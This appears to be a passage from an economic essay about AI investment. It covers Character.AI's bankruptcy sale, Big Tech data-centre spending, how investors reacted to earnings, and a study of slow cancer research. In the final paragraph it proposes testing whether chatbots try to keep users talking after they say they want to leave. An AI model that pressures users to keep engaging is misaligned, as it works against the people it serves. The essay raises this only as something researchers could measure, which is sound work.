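Liability may have mattered more by cutting off new funding. Advertising income had grown fivefold in 13 months and computing costs were still falling, so the company might have covered its costs within another year or two. It needed funding until then, but Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. On this reading, Character.AI needed outside money because it captured little revenue from its users and computing was expensive, and the lawsuits help explain why it couldn't raise any.

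The legal pressure also reduced the audience. Starting in October 2025, the company restricted and eventually ended open-ended chats for users under 18. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) cites 2.1 million American accounts whose owners had said they were under 18. Ending the chats was a much more direct response to alleged harm than Meta's time limits for teenagers, and it came from a company with far less money to defend itself.

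Competition is the cause with the weakest evidence. PYMNTS reported 20 million monthly users in February 2025, so the app had apparently lost about 8 million by the time it went bankrupt. Some may have left for Chai, or for ChatGPT with a friendlier personality. But the company had also shut minors out of its main feature and switched to cheaper models, and we can't tell from the totals which of these changes drove people away. Switching to open-weight models would also have made the product easier to copy.

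### What the audience fetched

On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a company called Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models. The bid was worth just over $32 million, or about six months of the app's income. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid a further $20 million for some legal claims and a licence to use some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

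The audience is worth somewhat more than the fall from $1 billion to $32 million suggests. Before the sale, Disney had hired 66 of the company's 86 staff (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). The buyer also won't receive the accounts of users under 18, and it will have to run an app that was losing over $8 million a month. A company with cheaper models and its own advertisers might earn much more from the same users.

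Character.AI could measure the time users spent on its service as precisely as Meta can, and they spent a lot of time on it, but the company failed to make that engagement profitable.

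## Where AI investment went in 2025 and 2026

While Character.AI failed to raise money despite users spending two hours a day with its characters, the largest technology companies roughly doubled their spending on data centres and chips. Gerut cites an estimate from the research firm Visible Alpha that capital expenditure on technology infrastructure will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) gives a similar figure for 2026 from another data firm, FactSet, which also counts finance leases and customers' prepayments.

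Four companies account for most AI investment. The table shows their spending plans for 2026, as collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and where each company expects the income to come from.

| Company | Planned spending in 2026 | Expected source of income | Published split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | Mostly cloud customers | Cloud versus everything else |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | Search and YouTube ads, cloud customers, sales of its own AI chips | None by source of income |
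| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Cloud customers, subscriptions such as Copilot | None by source of income |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Ads now; subscriptions, business agents and perhaps rented computing power later | None by source of income |

If Meta and Alphabet spent every dollar on feeds and ads, those uses would account for about $340 billion out of $730 billion, or 47%. The true share is probably much lower, because Alphabet's spending also supports a cloud business whose revenue doubled in a year. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, spent $51.1 billion in the third quarter, compared with $34.9 billion for the whole of Meta. Over the year to that quarter, capital expenditure rose by 118% at Amazon, 114% at Alphabet and 80% at Meta. Fitzgerald's total implies a rise of about 30% at Microsoft. On these figures, cloud computing received at least as much of the new money as engagement and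 advertising did.

A cloud provider can easily measure its return because customers pay for what they use. The customers' own returns may be much less certain, as they are for advertisers. 罗 (2026), in *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* ("Alphabet falls more than 9% after hours"), notes that investors have worried about how much Oracle, another cloud company, depends on OpenAI. If an AI laboratory pays its cloud bill with money raised from investors, the cloud company can record a solid return on a data centre even though those investors have not yet earned one.

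The accounts don't divide spending more finely, largely because the same chips can do several jobs. Alphabet says that about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres, but the same servers could rank ads or train its Gemini models. In July, Mark Zuckerberg said, without giving amounts, that "a substantial amount of the compute goes towards training models" and that the rest went to everything from ads to new products. AI is hard to separate from other business even at AWS, where customers who buy AI also buy more ordinary storage and computing, according to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

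A 7% increase in Meta's advertising revenue would cover the yearly depreciation on its $140 billion budget, though not electricity or staff, if the increase lasted as long as the equipment. This estimate assumes that Meta divides its spending between servers and buildings as Alphabet does, and that the servers last six years, as Alphabet expects of its own. It also assumes that the buildings last 20 years, which is within Alphabet's range of seven to 40 for data centres. The servers and buildings would then lose about $17.6 billion of their value each year, while Meta's advertising revenue is running at about $252 billion a year. Better ranking could conceivably produce a 7% increase, so the size of the budget doesn't prove that Meta is betting on a distant payoff. However, another budget of the same size next year would require another 7%.

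### What investors rewarded

On Meta's July call, Zuckerberg didn't say which new product would first show the "quantifiable material" return that Nowak had asked about. *Investors Are Getting Fed Up with Meta's Pricey AI Bet* (Patton, 2026) reports that the shares fell by as much as 10% that evening. They closed the next day down 7.95%, according to *U.S. stocks advance as tech shares rebound* (Xinhua, 2026). Meta had just reported measured gains in engagement, so investors may have been objecting to the part of its spending that had no measured return.

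The other results from that season and the next make this harder to believe. The October figures come mainly from Gerut and from Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Some of the share price moves are from after-hours trading.

| Results | Share price | What investors learned |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, July | −8% | Revenue beat forecasts; profit missed them |
| Microsoft, July | +15% | Its cloud service, Azure, had passed $100 billion a year |
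| Amazon, July | +9% | Revenue and cloud growth beat forecasts |
| Meta, October | +5% | Revenue beat forecasts; free cash flow was negative |
| Alphabet, October | −13% | Cloud revenue doubled; search revenue missed forecasts; free cash flow was negative |
| Amazon, October | −7% | Revenue and profit missed forecasts; free cash flow was negative |
| Microsoft, October | +4% | Azure grew by 48%; capital expenditure was below forecasts |

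Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, was negative at Meta, Alphabet and Amazon in October, yet Meta's shares rose. Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) links the results to confidence that AI spending was improving the business. Alphabet had a measurable return in its cloud division, where revenue of $30.7 billion beat the forecast by $1.6 billion, but it had the worst trading day in its history. Chittum points to search revenue, which grew by 12% when analysts had expected 15%, and to fears that AI was replacing search. Alphabet had also lost $8.7 billion on its holdings in other companies, according to 罗.

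Share prices react to surprises. If investors expect a better ranking model to add $1 billion in profit and it does, the price may not move, even though they value the $1 billion in full. So Meta's engagement gains may have had no effect on its share price in July because investors already expected them.

The July fall also has explanations unrelated to AI. *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (Ortutay, 2026) reports earnings of $6.18 a share, $1.01 less than the $7.19 analysts had expected. Meta had recorded $2.4 billion in legal charges and $1.2 billion in severance pay, which together cost about $1.17 a share after tax at its 16% rate. This is more than the whole shortfall, so AI spending didn't cause the miss unless analysts had already allowed for the charges. The midpoint of Meta's revenue forecast for the next quarter was also about $600 million below what analysts expected.

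Seven price moves, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, are far too few to separate these explanations. If investors add 3 points, on average, when a company reports a measured return on AI, detecting this would take about 180 announcements with such a report and 180 without, by the sample-size rule from the first section. Four companies reporting every quarter would need over 22 years to make that many. Researchers could use hundreds of listed companies instead, but they would still have to account for everything else each company announced on the same day.

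Oracle's shares offer slight evidence that investors don't simply prefer returns that can already be measured. They rose by as much as 13% on 28 October after the company forecast that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of its 2028 financial year. Oracle also promised to limit its borrowing and reduce capital expenditure in 2029, however, and investors may have been rewarding that instead. The next day, Amazon predicted that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and its shares fell, but it had also missed its forecasts and said it would spend more.

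### Research that takes 18 years to pay off

Cancer research provides better evidence on whether slow measurement puts investors off, because the time needed for a result depends largely on the disease. A trial usually has to show that a drug helps patients live longer, which takes the most time when they would live for many years anyway. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments. A company paid for a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early cancer.

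Budish and colleagues matched trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, most of them defined by a type and stage of cancer. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 8.7% fewer trials. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, compared with more than 17,000 for cancers that had come back.

This pattern could have causes other than the delay. Early cancers may be harder to treat with drugs, or dying patients may want new drugs more. To test whether the delay mattered, Budish and colleagues used surrogate endpoints, which are early signs that predict whether a patient will live longer. For leukaemias and lymphomas, regulators have long accepted blood counts and related measures of bone marrow as surrogate endpoints, so a trial of a drug for these cancers can be short even if the patients will live for years.

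Among these blood cancers, those with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers, and the extra trials were concentrated where survival was high. Among cancers that kill quickly, where any trial is short, blood cancers did not have detectably more trials than others. If they were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials in that group too.

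Even an investor willing to wait would prefer a faster trial, other things being equal, because patients benefit sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private funding. Both went less often to patient groups with high survival rates, but private funding declined significantly more steeply as survival rose. They conclude that companies invest less in slow research than would be best for society.

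Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, estimates the loss at 1.07 years of life per patient, or 890,000 years for Americans diagnosed in 2003. At $100,000 per year of life, that is worth $89 billion. The estimate assumes that with earlier measurement, survival for other cancers would have improved as it did for blood cancers. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, whereas the gains for other cancers were concentrated among the deadliest (American Economic Association, *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?*, 2015).

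### How much of this applies to AI?

Drug companies have a reason for haste that AI companies mostly lack. A patent normally lasts 20 years and starts when the company files it, so a drug that takes 18 years to reach the market has only two years of protection left, or a few more with an extension. Leaving out the chance of failure, the study's model values a project at

π × Σ (ηδ)ᵗ

summed from the year the product goes on sale to the last year of the patent. Here π is the yearly profit, and δ is how much society values a benefit next year compared with one now. The term η measures the company's extra impatience. It is 1 if the company is as patient as society and smaller if it isn't.

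In the table, δ is 0.95, and η is 1 for a patient company and 0.95 for an impatient one. The table shows the value of a 3-year project divided by that of an 18-year project with the same yearly profit.

| | Profits stop after 20 years | Profits never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Patient company | 13 | 2.2 |
| Impatient company | 21 | 4.7 |

In this example, the patent limit matters more than impatience. Budish and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the real effect came from each. Feeds and chatbots have no patent limit of this kind, so the same delay should deter AI companies much less. Their servers wear out in about six years, but the companies can use them for other work during the delay. AI companies can also sell a product before anyone has shown that it helps, which drug companies generally can't.

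The study shows more clearly that investment increases when an early measure becomes available. For blood counts, the measure was a good one, but later research raises doubts about others. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* found that only a third of trials used overall survival as a main measure. It warns that a common substitute, the time a patient survives without the cancer getting worse, is very often not valid. *Cancer medicines* argues that the substitute measures offering the fastest route to market have dominated "whether valid or not".

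Platforms similarly use engagement with feeds as a fast substitute for measuring whether people are better off. If fast measures attract money regardless of their quality, inventing better ones, such as Meta's predictions of survey answers, may redirect more money than asking companies to be patient. But platforms have no equivalent of a drug regulator to decide which measures are acceptable.

### Are listed companies short-sighted?

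The impatience in the model is usually called short-termism, and publicly traded companies are often criticized for it. The economist Jeremy Stein and others have argued that conflicts of interest within firms can make them too impatient. For example, a manager whose pay depends on this year's share price might cut research that investors can't see in order to raise reported profits.

Budish and colleagues say there is little evidence for or against this, partly because the behaviour is by definition hidden from the market. They cite Shai Bernstein's finding that listed firms pursue lower-quality research than privately held ones. However, Bernstein did not directly measure how long the projects took, so lower quality need not mean a shorter horizon.

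The AI boom looks like evidence on the other side. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and several of them told investors to expect still more spending in 2027. Zuckerberg and Alphabet's founders control most of the votes at their companies, so they can ignore unhappy shareholders. Nobody has that power at Amazon or Microsoft, yet those two plan to spend a combined $390 billion, compared with $340 billion for Meta and Alphabet.

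Impatience could also make a company spend too much. If investors reward companies that look serious about AI, a manager who cares only about this year's share price may build data centres and neglect staff training, because the results of training are harder for investors to see. The boom therefore suggests that listed companies will take on some slow projects, but not that they judge such projects well.

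### A distant bet and the ads that help pay for it

Another explanation for the boom is that much of the money is a bet on general-purpose models, whose returns are distant and uncertain. Meta's choices, described earlier, support this explanation. Meta could have used its chips profitably in feeds and ads, and had offers to rent them at a premium, but it kept a substantial amount of computing power for training models. Zuckerberg said it would be "foolish" to sell all of it for a short-term profit, and called the investment "a big bet". In October, Meta said that Muse was still very expensive to run and would become profitable only after its cost efficiency improved more than tenfold and its revenue grew.

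This is nearly the opposite of what the first link predicts. The account fits less well for data centres that companies rent out. 罗 reports that Microsoft's business customers had signed contracts worth $677 billion in future revenue, about four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. That makes its building programme much less of a gamble, as long as the customers can pay. How much of the industry's $790 billion is a bet on distant returns therefore depends on how those customers use the computing power, which the cloud companies' financial statements don't show.

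One could still make the weaker complaint that ad profits pay for these bets and so influence what the new models are for. Ads do largely fund Meta's investment. In the third quarter, the company had capital expenditure of $34.9 billion and free cash flow of −$2.1 billion, which implies that its operations generated $32.8 billion, or 94% of the spending. Nearly all of its revenue came from ads. The same calculation gives 82% for Alphabet, though part of that cash came from its cloud business. Both companies needed savings or outside money for the rest. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, says the company has been relying more on debt. Meta has also brought in the investment firm BlackRock to share the cost of a data centre in Texas.

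There is some evidence for the second half too. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's new image and video models would add "a whole new and nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to its apps, making them more useful and engaging. Meta's plan to charge for AI agents by results also copies its ad business. A laboratory inside an advertising company has users, data and a billing system ready for products like these, and these resources very likely have some effect on what it builds.

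But the source of a company's money doesn't determine what the company aims for. Alphabet's ad profits helped build a cloud business that sells computing to other companies and earned $11.1 billion in operating profit in a single quarter. A company without ads can also want people to keep coming back, as OpenAI did before it sold any. Researchers could look for advertising's influence by giving chatbots from Meta and Anthropic the test suggested earlier, in which users say they are about to log off, and repeating it with each new version. If Meta's models became steadily more likely to try to keep people talking and Anthropic's didn't, that would suggest the advertising business was influencing how Meta's models behave, although the two companies differ in many other ways.
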